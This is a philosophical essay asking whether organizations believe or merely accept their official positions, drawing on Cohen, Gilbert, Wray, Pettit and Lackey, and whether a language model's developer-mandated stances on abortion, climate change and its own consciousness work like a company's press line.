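# Do organizations believe or only accept, and are a language model's developer-set positions like corporate statements?

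## Belief, acceptance and the positions developers set for their models

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learned to write by predicting text from a very large body of human writing. Suppose a user asks the chatbot whether abortion is wrong. It answers that people disagree for serious reasons, then describes the view that a fetus has a right to life and the view that a woman has the right to decide what happens in her own body, without choosing between them. When the user asks for its own view, it politely says it would rather not take a side.

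The developer may well have arranged for that answer. Companies that build language models write behavior specifications, which state how a model should behave. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. A mandated position is a stance that the developer's specification, training or standing instructions tell the model to take, such as neutrality on abortion. It resembles the line that a company gives its press office. Philosophers were debating whether companies believe such lines well before chatbots existed. Some hold that a company or committee that "believes" something has only adopted it as a working position, and others reply that groups can really believe things. How much of that debate applies to chatbots is an open question, and it depends first on the difference between believing something and accepting it.

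### Believing and accepting

According to the entry *Belief* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of mind mostly use "belief" for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. This includes small matters, such as that a mug is on the desk, and a person is thinking about hardly any of her beliefs at any moment. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter describes beliefs as the default background for reasoning and planning, and as states that change more or less automatically in response to new evidence. She adopts the standard view that people cannot simply choose to believe something because believing it would be useful. Beliefs also stay the same across settings. In her example, it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun.

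The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), and much of the later argument about groups starts from his wording. Gilbert and Pilchman quote both of his definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. To believe a proposition p is to be disposed, when one attends to the matter, "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p". To accept p is to have or adopt "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". A person who accepts p uses it as a premise in deciding what to do or think in a particular context, and she can do this whether or not p feels true to her.

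The usual illustration is a defense lawyer who is convinced by the evidence that her client is guilty but accepts that he is innocent while she tries the case. She picks witnesses, raises objections and writes her closing argument from that premise. Soter contrasts this with brunch with friends, where she no longer accepts it. She doesn't have to deceive herself to do this, and she isn't just performing if Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, is right that this kind of acceptance is more than supposition or pretence and belongs with the attitudes that guide what a person does.

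A person can also believe something without accepting it. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but not accept that it is until she has checked, because a fall could injure her badly. Belief and acceptance can also coincide, as when a philosopher who believes in God accepts God's existence as a premise in a proof. So someone who accepts a proposition may or may not believe it.

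Soter proposes that acceptance works as a gate. On this account, when the lawyer's acceptance runs against her belief, she still believes her client is guilty but keeps that belief from having its normal effects on her reasoning and action. She does so with the same mechanisms people use to regulate their emotions. Soter bases this proposal about human psychology on research into emotion regulation.

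Cohen's account of belief has won less support than his distinction between belief and acceptance. He treats believing as a matter of feeling, so on his account a thing without feelings has no beliefs. That would settle the question for companies and chatbots if they have no feelings. Gilbert and Pilchman report two objections. Raimo Tuomela argues that these supposed feelings amount to little more than the thought that the proposition is true. Leslie Stevenson gives examples of feelings of the right sort that are not beliefs, such as a bereaved person's feeling that their spouse is in the house despite knowing that the spouse is dead.

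Representationalists hold that a belief requires a stored representation that plays the right part in inference and planning. Dispositionalists look at the whole pattern of what someone does and would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispositional view with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines and field goals even if nobody knows what is going on in his head. A dispositionalist can likewise ask whether a language model has beliefs without first settling whether it feels anything.

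In the debate about groups, most writers no longer use feelings to distinguish belief from acceptance. They use a list of six contrasts instead, which Gilbert and Pilchman take from a 2007 article by Kay Mathiesen.

| | Acceptance | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the will | voluntary | involuntary |
| Aim | utility | truth |
| What shapes it | practical goals | evidence |
| Integration with one's other views | exempt | expected |
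| Context | holds in a particular context | holds across contexts |
| Degrees | all-or-nothing | comes in degrees |

People expect a person's beliefs to be integrated, meaning that they fit together, and if two of them clash, she ought to resolve the conflict. The lawyer's premise that her client is innocent clashes with much of what she believes about the night in question, but she has no reason to resolve that conflict. Belief also comes in degrees, and a standard way to measure them is by betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open. Acceptance has no such scale, so once the lawyer has accepted her client's innocence, she argues from it without qualification.

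The list is a working tool, and philosophers dispute parts of it. Some hold that human belief is fragmented, so that a person can believe something in one setting but not in another. Gilbert and Pilchman worry more generally that philosophers drew these contrasts by reflecting on individual people, so the contrasts may not cleanly sort the states of a committee. This worry applies at least as strongly to a language model.

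### How a position reaches a model

OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec is written primarily for humans and is an interface, distinct from the methods that produce the model's behavior. Those methods are of two kinds, fine-tuning and the system prompt. In fine-tuning, the developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further, on sample answers or by rewarding the answers that graders prefer. This changes the numbers inside the model that determine what it writes, so the resulting tendencies are present in every later conversation. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or a company that deploys the model in its own product, places before the conversation. The model processes these instructions together with the user's words, but the model's internal numbers don't change, and the instructions stop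 having any effect once someone removes them.

The two routes can conflict, and OpenAI has rules for that. Its Spec makes objectivity a default that a user or a deploying company can override only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

Fine-tuning is also less exact than the word "specification" suggests. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations unlike those in training. Two models could therefore give the same neutral reply about abortion but have quite different underlying dispositions.

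The positions change by decision. People from across the company can propose edits to the Spec, and a group drawn from many departments approves them before a new version appears. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision of August 18, 2026 that, among other things, clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises in a question.

### Three kinds of mandated position

The positions developers set for their models differ from one another in ways that matter for the comparison with belief. When a developer tells a model not to take a side on abortion, the model is withholding an opinion, and it is hard to say which proposition it believes or accepts, if it does either. It can't be "abortion is wrong" or "abortion is permissible". The best candidates are propositions about the question or the speaker, such as that reasonable people disagree, or that a chatbot talking to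 millions of people ought not to push them toward either side.

Other positions are claims for the model to affirm. For example, a developer may want its model to state plainly that humans are warming the climate, without treating the matter as a debate between equal sides. The proposition here is easy to identify, and because it is true, a model trained only on scientific writing would probably state it without any instruction from the developer. The sentence alone therefore doesn't show whether the developer's wish or the evidence is responsible for it.

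The remaining kind of position is a self-description, such as whether the chatbot is conscious. The developer decides in advance whether the chatbot should affirm this, deny it or call the question unresolved. Unlike a press officer, who normally answers questions about a separate product, the chatbot is the product, and it answers in the first person. Its training text is also a poor guide, since nearly everyone who wrote "I am conscious" was a human writing truthfully about themselves.

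### Four readings of a stated position

When a model states a mandated position, whose position is it, and what attitude, if any, goes with it? There are at least four answers, and each leads to different expectations about what the model will do elsewhere. Cases in which nobody asks for the position directly help test these answers. For example, a user might ask for a plan for a vineyard that should still be producing in 2060 and say nothing about the climate, or a teacher might ask the model to grade two equally good student essays, one for and one against legal abortion.

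On the spokesperson reading, the mandated position is the developer's and the model voices it. A spokesperson has the authority to make statements that count as an organization's own. If the model is like that, its statements should follow the developer's decisions. When the developer changes its position, a properly retrained model should give the new one, whether or not there is new evidence. It would also be reasonable to hold the developer to what the model says. The vineyard and the essays are of little help here, because a press officer's statement is the company's whether she shares its view, privately doubts it or has never thought about it.

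On the model-acceptance reading, the model itself holds the position as a policy that it follows without believing it, as the lawyer does. One would expect the position to serve as a premise for more than the sentence that expresses it, so that in its role as an assistant the model allows for hotter summers in the vineyard and grades the two essays evenly. One would also expect the position to lapse where the policy does not apply, perhaps under a different system prompt. If acceptance in a model resembled what Soter describes in people, some contrary leaning might persist and appear in those cases. The first row of the table is a problem for this reading, because acceptance is supposed to be voluntary and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have chosen a stance that fine-tuning gave it.

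According to the belief reading, training has given the model the position as a belief, or as something that works like one. The model should then account for climate warming in the vineyard plan without being asked, under any system prompt that does not tell it to set the position aside, and this should fit with what it writes about glaciers or insurance. Strong contrary data should lower its stated confidence, but an instruction alone should not, although the model might still argue the other side when told to, as any debater can. The prediction for abortion is less definite because it depends on which proposition the model is supposed to believe.

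The remaining possibility is the speech-rule reading, on which there is only a rule about what to say and nobody holds an attitude to the content. A comparable case is a recorded message telling callers that their call is important. The company chose the words, but no one there may have any view about the call. If a mandated position is like this, it should appear where the rule applies and be unreliable everywhere else. The model gives the neutral reply to the direct question about abortion, but its grades may favor one of the essays. Its vineyard plan may assume the weather of 1990. It could deny being conscious when asked, then describe two messages later how bored it was that afternoon.

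Some of these readings are compatible. The spokesperson reading is about whose position it is, while the model-acceptance and belief readings are about the model's own attitude. A model could therefore speak for its developer and also believe what it says, as many press officers do. Different readings may also fit different kinds of position. A model might have something like a belief about the climate but only a rule about what to say about abortion.

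## The argument that organizations only accept

Some philosophers think that organizations never believe anything and only accept positions, like the lawyer who argues from her client's innocence without believing in it. On their view, a safety board that is said to believe a bridge is sound has only adopted that position and reasons from it. Margaret Gilbert (2002) called these philosophers rejectionists in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups*. If they are right about organizations, and a model's mandated position is like an organization's, the model-acceptance reading gains some support. Their argument responds to Gilbert's own account of group belief, which she developed because she thought a much simpler one failed.

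### Counting the members

The simple view, which Gilbert and Pilchman call the summative account, is that a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe. Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that talk of a group's beliefs is plainly metaphorical and always an indirect way of describing its members. In his example, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that all or most industrial workers are. Cohen held much the same view, though he allowed that a speaker might mean most of the group's official representatives instead.

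The summative account assumes only that individual people have beliefs, which everybody already agrees on, and doesn't require a group consciousness. It also suits some sentences well. When a newspaper reports that Italians believe the economy is getting worse, readers take this as a claim about individual Italians, not about a view they adopted together.

Other sentences fit it badly. Gilbert and Pilchman describe Joe, who tells Karen it's a lovely day because he wants to say something pleasant. Karen agrees because she wants to be agreeable. When they meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" That seems a fair thing to say, whatever Joe and Karen privately think. Philosophers often add the case of a hiring committee. Some members rank Brown first and Chen last, the others do the reverse, and everyone puts Adams in the middle. After hours of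 argument they settle on Adams. Gilbert's allies would say that the committee now believes Adams should get the job, although no member thinks so.

A defender of the summative account can reject this description of the cases. "The committee chose Adams" sounds natural, but "the committee believes Adams is the best candidate" sounds less so, at least to some people. If people's judgments about the case differ, the simpler theory has an advantage.

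Better evidence against the summative account is that one party can object when another contradicts what they agreed on. Suppose Joe tells Fred that it's a miserable day. Karen can fairly object that he agreed with her a minute ago. If "we think" meant only that two people happened to share an opinion, Joe would just have changed his mind, and Karen would have nothing to complain about.

The summative account may still be right about some groups. Broncano-Berrocal defends a version of it in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, and he notes that people attribute beliefs to markets and even mobs as well as to boards, courts and juries. The members of a market haven't agreed on a view, so counting how many of them hold a belief may be the best way to tell whether the market holds it. Boards and juries have ways of settling on a view together.

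### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert starts with an ordinary decision. When Jake decides to go to the store, he commits himself, but only in the sense that he ought to go, all else being equal. This "ought" isn't specifically moral. He made the commitment alone and can cancel it alone by changing his mind.

People form a joint commitment when each of them openly expresses readiness to commit them all together in a certain way. Once everyone has done so, the commitment binds them all, and unless they have some special understanding, it lapses only if everyone agrees. This makes it different from a set of personal commitments like Jake's. If six people each privately decide to go to the store, any of them can drop out without consulting the rest.

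On Gilbert's account, a group believes that p when its members are jointly committed to believe that p as a body. This means roughly that, in the relevant settings, they will together act and speak as a single believer that p would. A member speaking as a member must therefore not contradict p unless she marks the remark as her own, for example by saying "Personally, I doubt whether p." How far the commitment extends beyond speech depends on the content of the belief. A collective belief that smoking is bad constrains the members' own smoking, while a collective belief that the universe began with a big bang leaves their daily behavior much the same.

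Members owe this conduct to one another. According to Gilbert, this is why they feel entitled to rebuke someone who departs from the group's position, as Karen might rebuke Joe, though they may think it wiser to keep quiet. Merely sharing an opinion does not entitle people to rebuke each other in this way.

Members don't have to believe that p to enter such a commitment. One may want the discussion to end, and another may be deferring to somebody powerful or hoping to please him. Members may come to believe it afterwards, since a person with no opinion of her own who has to keep voicing the group's will probably adopt it. But in principle every member could go on thinking that p is false.

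Gilbert thinks such commitments arise all the time in conversation, whenever one person proposes something and the others go along with it. She also thinks they are what turns people into a group. Her examples range from families and clubs to two people playing an impromptu game of catch.

Large organizations mostly don't work by conversation among everyone, but their members can jointly commit to believe as a body whatever their leader says in a certain setting. If the leader then declares that eating meat is wrong, the members are jointly committed to that view, even if they haven't heard about it. Tuomela (1992) worked out a similar idea in more detail in *Group beliefs*. On his account, the members or their representatives, acting in their proper roles, jointly accept a view, which commits all the members to accept it and keep accepting it. A board can therefore settle a company's view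 of its own product even if most of the staff have never considered the question.

### Three routes to rejectionism

Rejectionists generally don't dispute that Gilbert has described something real, but they say it is acceptance rather than belief. Tuomela's use of the word "accept" already suggests this view, but rejectionists have reached it in several ways.

Cohen argues that organizations can accept but not believe, because he thinks believing is a matter of feeling. An organization, he wrote, "is not exposed at all to the chemical or physiological stimulation of feelings". It can put what it accepts into words, as human adults can, so it can adopt premises and pursue goals. The argument depends on his view of belief and doesn't use any of the six contrasts between acceptance and belief that came out of the later debate. Gilbert and Pilchman add that even if Cohen was right about individual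 people, he may have left open what belief is in a group.

Overgaard and Salice, in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, give a related argument that does not rely on feelings. They hold that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to access its content in a conscious judgment. If groups have no consciousness of their own, then they do not literally have beliefs. This condition also accounts for Stevenson's bereaved person, who doesn't judge that the dead spouse is in the house and so doesn't believe it. But many dispositionalists will not agree that belief requires this link to consciousness. Someone who thinks Rudolfo the alien has beliefs about tax deadlines has little reason to deny, on this ground, that a tax authority has them. The argument would also imply that a language model without consciousness has no beliefs, whatever else it could do.

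K. Brad Wray relies on the differences between belief and acceptance in what they aim at and what shapes them. He argues that a group adopts its view as a means to realizing its goals, which is how acceptance works. He also thinks that calling these views beliefs would make groups look irrational. Suppose a union maintains that the employer can afford an 8 percent raise, then after a long strike maintains that 4 percent is the most it can afford, although the company's accounts have not changed. If these were beliefs, the union would have changed its mind for reasons unrelated to whether it was right, but if they are acceptances, it has sensibly changed its working position.

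Wray's argument works well for bargaining positions and much of what a press office puts out, but less well for groups whose goals include finding out the truth. An accident investigation board that settled on a cause because it was convenient would have failed at its job, so it serves its goals by following the evidence. Individuals' beliefs also sometimes come from wishful thinking, and they still count as beliefs. Wray therefore needs to show that groups take up views for the sake of their goals, as someone adopts a policy, and not only that goals influence what groups think. Whether they do seems to vary a good deal from one group to another.

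Meijers, Tuomela and Hakli rely on the point that people can accept a proposition at will but can't believe it at will. People can bring about a belief indirectly. A husband who would like to think that his wife never flirts can turn away whenever a man approaches her at a party, so that he has little evidence to the contrary. But he can't adopt the belief directly, as he could adopt a premise. Meijers allows that some talk of group belief only summarizes what the members believe, as an opinion poll does. He treats the views that groups reach by agreement as acceptances, because the group adopts a policy of using the proposition when it deliberates. Hakli argues that groups, unlike individuals, can adopt or abandon their views as they see fit.

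If group views are voluntary in this way, it is reasonable to demand more of groups than of individual believers. A woman may be justified in believing that she has met a man before even if she can't say how she knows. But when a company deliberately adopts the position that its product is safe, others can fairly ask for its reasons, and it is hard to see how the position could be justified if the company has none.

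### Who wills a group's view

Gilbert's reply to the argument from the will starts from the premise that nobody can accept a proposition on someone else's behalf without special authorization. The lawyer can accept that her client is innocent, but the judge doesn't thereby accept it. So whoever accepts something must have willed that acceptance, and a group's view is an acceptance only if the group itself willed it, not just its members one by one. The exception for authorization leaves room for a board to adopt a planning assumption for its company and perhaps, though this is much less clear, for a developer to adopt a position for its model.

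Gilbert and Pilchman then describe six strangers in a train compartment who haven't made eye contact with one another. One says, "Phew! It's far too stuffy in here," and the rest murmur "Yes indeed" or "Agreed!" Gilbert and Pilchman take it that the six now collectively believe that the compartment is too stuffy. On Gilbert's account, people become a group by making a joint commitment, and these six made their first one when they agreed about the air. Acceptance has to be willed, and no group existed beforehand to will this view, so the view isn't an acceptance.

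There are at least two ways to resist this. One is to say that a group can form in the same act by which it adopts its first position. The founders of a club might sign a single document that both creates the club and commits it to opposing a new road. It would be strange to say that the club has no policy on the road because it didn't exist beforehand. The strangers might likewise become a group and accept that the air is stuffy in a single act.

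The other way to answer the train case is to concede it and limit the claim to organizations. Gilbert and Pilchman aim to refute the view that group belief as such is a kind of acceptance, and one counterexample is enough for that. But Cohen claimed only that organizations typically accept premises. A company that announces its view of a product existed long before it had the view, so the train case doesn't apply to it.

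Gilbert and Pilchman also give an example of a group that already exists. The members of a philosophy department have been meeting for many hours when one professor says, "This meeting has gone on long enough." There is a general murmur of assent, so the department now collectively believes that the meeting is too long. The department existed beforehand and could have willed this view, but Gilbert and Pilchman think it didn't. Even when members publicly express their wills as members, those wills don't on their own amount to a will of the group. The group has to establish its will separately, however informally.

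To illustrate this, Gilbert and Pilchman describe an earlier part of the same meeting, when the professors are discussing low morale in the department. One of them, who has studied how athletic teams keep their spirits up, says that the faculty need to believe, collectively, that theirs is one of the best departments in the world. The others agree. Gilbert and Pilchman say the group has resolved something about its own beliefs, so there is a group will. Nobody said anything comparable about the length of the meeting.

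This seems to demand more of a department than anyone demands of a person. When the lawyer accepts that her client is innocent, she doesn't first resolve to accept it. Adopting the premise is itself the act of will. A rejectionist can say the same of the department. When the members murmur their assent as members, the department adopts its view, without also needing a resolution about which views to have. Gilbert and Pilchman would need an independent reason to think that a group's act of will always involves this further step, and they don't offer much of one.

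The remaining question is whether a group that wills itself to hold a view can succeed directly. Suppose Fran and her partner Trudy agree that they need to believe, as a couple, that their future is bright. Gilbert observes that this agreement doesn't yet give them the belief, because they still have to jointly commit to it. They might do so when, after a pause, Trudy says cheerfully, "Our future is indeed bright!" and Fran agrees. Because this step separates willing the belief from having it, Gilbert concludes that the belief may still be involuntary in the relevant sense.

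Hakli replies that although a new joint commitment is necessary, "nothing special is required for that". Gilbert and Pilchman answer that many things could go wrong in between. For example, someone might interrupt the conversation, one of the women might have second thoughts, or both might lose interest.

Hakli seems to have the stronger argument here. Interruptions and second thoughts can also come between deciding to close a window and closing it, yet people still close windows at will. Individual belief is different. A woman who has decided that she ought to believe her future is bright may have no distractions and fully intend to succeed, and still not come to believe it. Fran and Trudy, by contrast, can form their joint view just by saying a sentence and agreeing with it.

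Gilbert and Pilchman allow that Hakli may be right about Fran and Trudy. They note that if he is, and their own view of the train and the department is right too, then group belief is neither belief nor acceptance. But this conclusion depends on the train and department cases, which are weaker than Gilbert and Pilchman suggest.

Gilbert has another argument that may be stronger. She holds that "collective acceptance" is a better name for something other than group belief. Suppose a city council agrees to assume, for the purpose of drawing up next year's budget, that a state grant will arrive. Its members would readily drop that premise in other discussions. The same council has also agreed, after an inspection, that the old bridge is unsafe. If group belief is just acceptance, it becomes harder to say how the council's attitudes to the bridge and the grant differ. A rejectionist can reply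 that both are acceptances and that one has a wider scope. But that difference is close to the one between the lawyer's premise and the lawyer's belief, and here it arises within a single group.

### The rest of the table

Kay Mathiesen's table has three more rows, on integration, context and degrees. Mathiesen herself and Deborah Tollefsen have both objected that these contrasts don't separate groups from individual believers as clearly as rejectionists need. They have a point about all three, though more about some than others.

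Integration supports Gilbert's view. Members who emulate a single believer must not say anything inconsistent with p when they speak as members, so the group, unlike the lawyer, is under some pressure to keep its views consistent. In practice, a big firm's legal and marketing departments may contradict each other for years, but outsiders who notice treat this as a fault the firm ought to correct, as they would if one person's beliefs conflicted.

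The row about context is harder to apply because it isn't obvious whose context counts. A company spokeswoman may drop the company's position at dinner, much as the lawyer drops a premise, but she is no longer speaking for the company then. The relevant test is whether the company itself takes the same position with customers, regulators and its own engineers. Some companies do so with some positions. But if a company tells customers that a part is safe and tells its engineers to plan for the part's failure, it is treating its statement to customers as something less than a belief.

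The fact that belief comes in degrees gives the rejectionists some support. A joint commitment is either in force or not, and agreeing with a proposal doesn't come in degrees either. A group can agree that something is very likely, as a panel of climate scientists might, but then the degree is part of what they agree on, and they still agree on it outright. Perhaps degrees are easier to find in what an organization stakes. A firm that sets aside more money for a lawsuit as its chances get worse is doing something like adjusting the price it would pay for a bet. This raises the old question about members and groups again, since the degrees of belief may belong to the firm or only to its accountants.

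Another question is whether anything could have acceptances but no beliefs. An agent that adopts a premise because it serves a goal must take the premise to serve that goal. If this too is only an acceptance, adopted to serve some goal, the same question arises about it. Rejectionists can answer this for organizations, because the members have beliefs. On their view, a company can have only acceptances because its directors believe that the company line will help sales. A language model has no members whose beliefs could play this role. Anyone who says that a model accepts its mandated position must either credit it with some beliefs or explain how it can accept things without them.

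### A standard made for individuals

Gilbert and Pilchman's broadest objection is to the rejectionists' method of judging groups by standards drawn from individual people. They prefer the approach Plato took to justice in the *Republic*. Plato wants to know what makes a person just, but he investigates the city first, since people also call cities just. He expects this to help with the person, though he then examines the person largely in separate terms. Gilbert and Pilchman think philosophers should likewise find out what group belief is like before asking how much it has in common with individual belief. They wouldn't be surprised if it matched neither belief nor acceptance as they occur in individuals.

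Wray (2003), in *What Really Divides Gilbert and the Rejectionists?*, argues that rejectionism survives Gilbert's criticisms. He thinks the most powerful of them shows that the two sides are divided because they don't yet agree about what anyone may assume in an account of group belief. That seems right. Both sides agree about what happens in the train compartment and the department meeting but disagree about how to classify it. Rejectionists assume that "belief" should mean the same thing whoever has it. Gilbert gives more weight to the fact that people ordinarily say that groups believe things, and looks for whatever they are talking about when they say so.

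The complaint about method is also a problem for Gilbert. When people say that someone believes something, they normally expect the believer to give it up if there is enough evidence against it. If the standards for individual belief don't carry over to groups, it isn't clear that this expectation does either. A patient who hears that a drug company believes its pill is safe wants to know whether the company would notice if the pill were dangerous and then change its mind, not only whether its staff will keep saying so.

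Gilbert and Pilchman seem aware of this. They suggest that aiming at truth, properly spelled out, could be common to individual and group belief, and perhaps to belief in animals and other beings. But this isn't part of the joint commitment account. People can commit themselves to a view because they are tired of arguing, and under the account, a company's directors could commit themselves to a view they all know is false.

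## The argument that organizations can believe

Some philosophers who reject Gilbert's account still think that companies can have beliefs, but that a company must do more than agree on a position to believe it. Christian List and Philip Pettit ask whether a view guides what the group does and is responsive to reasons. Jennifer Lackey asks what the people who run the group believe and why. On either approach, a company's beliefs can differ from what it announces.

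### Judging a view by what it does

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) starts from a puzzle about voting. Three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay raise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and each of them can bear the loss of pay. They then vote as follows.

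| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

Each worker reasons correctly. A opposes the sacrifice because A thinks the protection wouldn't work, and B and C each oppose it because they reject a different premise. If the group votes on the sacrifice itself, it turns it down despite having endorsed every premise for it. If a chairperson takes votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, the group gives up the raise although none of its members thinks it should. Requiring a bigger majority doesn't remove the problem. When ten people vote on ten premises and each rejects a different one, every premise passes nine to one, but nobody accepts the conclusion.

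The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. Pettit argues that it affects almost any group with a purpose, because a group's earlier judgments become premises for later ones. In his example, a political party votes in March against raising taxes and in June for spending more on defense. In September it votes on whether to spend more on everything else. Of its three members, one wants no new taxes, more defense spending and less spending on everything else. Another wants no new taxes, less defense spending and more spending on everything else. The third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's views are consistent, but the party votes two to one for more spending of every kind and two to one against raising taxes to pay for it.

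A party that keeps making inconsistent judgments can't pursue its aims, and voters will ridicule it. So it has to let its past judgments settle some new questions, or revise an old judgment, even when most members would vote differently. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on a proposition can't usually be a function of its members' judgments on that same proposition. The group's judgments still depend entirely on what its members contribute, so this doesn't give it a spirit of its own, but members' votes on other questions may settle its judgment on this one.

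The voting puzzle alone doesn't show that groups have beliefs, because a rejectionist can say that the three workers only accepted a rule for reaching conclusions and then accepted the conclusion it gave them. Pettit argues that such a group has beliefs because of how it behaves afterwards. Over time, its judgments and goals continue to explain what it does, and it tends to drop a judgment when it gets evidence against it. Pettit thinks that anything that works this way has beliefs unless someone can say what is missing. One suggestion is that beliefs need some inherently mental material, but few philosophers now think that brain cells are inherently mental either. Another is that a believer's states must come from its own organization, not from being controlled remotely or rigged in advance. Pettit answers that groups form their judgments internally. A chatbot might have more trouble meeting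 this condition, since a developer can set its stance from outside with a system prompt.

Pettit acknowledges that groups are quite unlike people. Groups have no perception or memory of their own, their judgments are all-or-nothing, and they have views only on matters connected with their purpose. He calls them persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

Members can also manipulate a vote on premises. Suppose A sees where the vote is heading and votes that the danger isn't serious, although A thinks it is. That premise now fails by two votes to one, and the group keeps its raise, as A wanted. But the group has also officially judged that the danger isn't serious, although two of its three members think it is. Knowing what A wants might be more useful for predicting what the group will do next than knowing what the group has judged.

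Evidence from real groups also gives some reason to doubt that organizations have minds distinct from their members' minds. *Accounting for groups* finds that the judgments of a powerful international regulatory board violate each of the assumptions behind List and Pettit's argument, and that the behavior of individual members explains why. An empirical test in *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It suggested only that people expect more consistency from an individual than from majority voting. These results do less to weaken the idea that a group's view is a belief if it functions as one, because it could do so even if the group always agreed with its members.

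Groups also seem to have views that nobody voted on. Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022), in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, point out that a government can know its budget will run out before the end of the year although its members never agreed on this. A ship's crew can know how fast the ship is going although none of them has considered the question, because each sailor is busy with one part of the navigation. These cases are awkward for Gilbert, who requires an agreement, and for Hakli's argument that groups only accept things, which relies on groups adopting their views at will. Simion and colleagues add that many individual beliefs also come from careful deliberation. Animals and small children form most of their beliefs automatically and adults deliberate more, so groups may differ from adults only in deliberating even more.

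In *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), Richard Pettigrew gives the example of a university that pays women less and promotes them less often, although few people there believe that women's work is worth less. Its rules and habits together produce behavior that we would explain in a person by that belief, so it makes some sense to say that the university believes it.

This argument can be taken too far. Alexander Bird imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery that everyone then forgets, until a researcher finds it years later by searching an index. Bird holds that the scientific community knew the result all along. Simion and colleagues worry that Bird makes membership in the believing group so easy that even the person who delivers the scientists' mail would belong to it. A company might have a similarly forgotten test report in its archive. If belief is a matter of guiding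 action, the company doesn't believe the report's findings while the report affects nothing.

On this functional view, a drug company believes that its pill is safe if it plans its trials, its insurance and its advice to its own staff on that basis, and would change its mind if patients fell ill. If the claim appears only in advertisements, or the company would keep making it whatever the evidence, it is just a position. The test doesn't depend on facts about an organization's members, so one can also apply it to a language model. For example, one could ask the model for a vineyard plan without mentioning the climate and see whether the plan takes climate change into account.

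### The company that agrees with its own advertising

In *Group Belief*, Lackey (2020) begins with how people ordinarily talk. White House reporters asked the press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, whether the Trump administration believed in climate change. They presumably wanted to know more than the administration's agreed line.

Lackey's main example is a slightly fictionalized Philip Morris, the tobacco company. All its directors know and believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position is that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful. In the version on Oxford University Press's blog, the company then publishes this position in all its advertising and defends it against objections.

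To lie, one has to state something one believes to be false. If agreeing on a position were enough for a company to believe it, a company that agreed on the claims in its advertisements would believe them and so wouldn't be lying. Any company could avoid lying by first agreeing on what it was going to say. It could also avoid inconvenient knowledge by refusing to accept it. In a related case from *When Do Groups Know* in The Philosophers' Magazine, every member of a company believes that the dangers of smoking are a reason to put warning labels on the boxes, but they all refuse to accept this as the company's view.

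Lackey makes the same argument about bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines as speaking without caring whether what one says is true. After the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, environmental groups criticized the chemicals that BP was spraying to break up the oil. In Lackey's version, BP's managers agree that the chemicals are safe without caring whether they are, and announce it. The managers have committed themselves to a view, but it would be odd to say that the company believes it.

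One might defend Gilbert by saying that the tobacco board first committed itself to the truth about smoking and then to denying it in public. Lackey replies that the board need not have taken the first step. On Gilbert's account, the directors' private knowledge doesn't amount to a company belief, so they may have committed the company only to the denial. In the BP case, the managers had no earlier view at all.

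In another paper, *Group Belief*, Shokri compares what these boards are doing to a chess game in which one player has earned a second white queen. There is no spare, so the players agree to use a captured black queen as the white one for the rest of the game, though neither believes it is white. Tuomela imagined a communist party that maintains that capitalist countries will soon perish although none of its members thinks so, and called this a "spurious" group belief. Shokri thinks the party is just pretending.

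A rejectionist could welcome all these examples, since they suggest that an agreement produces something other than belief. But if companies never believe anything, then they never lie in the ordinary sense, and only their directors can. The rejectionist might reply that a company lies when it contradicts the premise it acts on, for example by denying that smoking causes cancer while setting money aside for lawsuits from cancer patients.

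Lackey thinks her objection also works against Pettit. She imagines a tobacco company with three directors, who agree that smoking is safe only if it doesn't cause lung cancer, emphysema or heart disease. Each director thinks smoking causes a different one of these diseases. For each disease, the directors vote two to one that smoking doesn't cause it, the same split as in the case of the three workers, so the company is committed to the claim that smoking is safe. Lackey says the company would be lying if it announced this, since every director believes the opposite.

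Dunn, reviewing Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups*, points out that a group might adopt a voting rule because it sincerely wants reliable answers, and write the rule into its charter. This weakens the objection, because members couldn't then choose the group's belief to suit themselves. The rule is fixed, and its inputs are what they actually believe.

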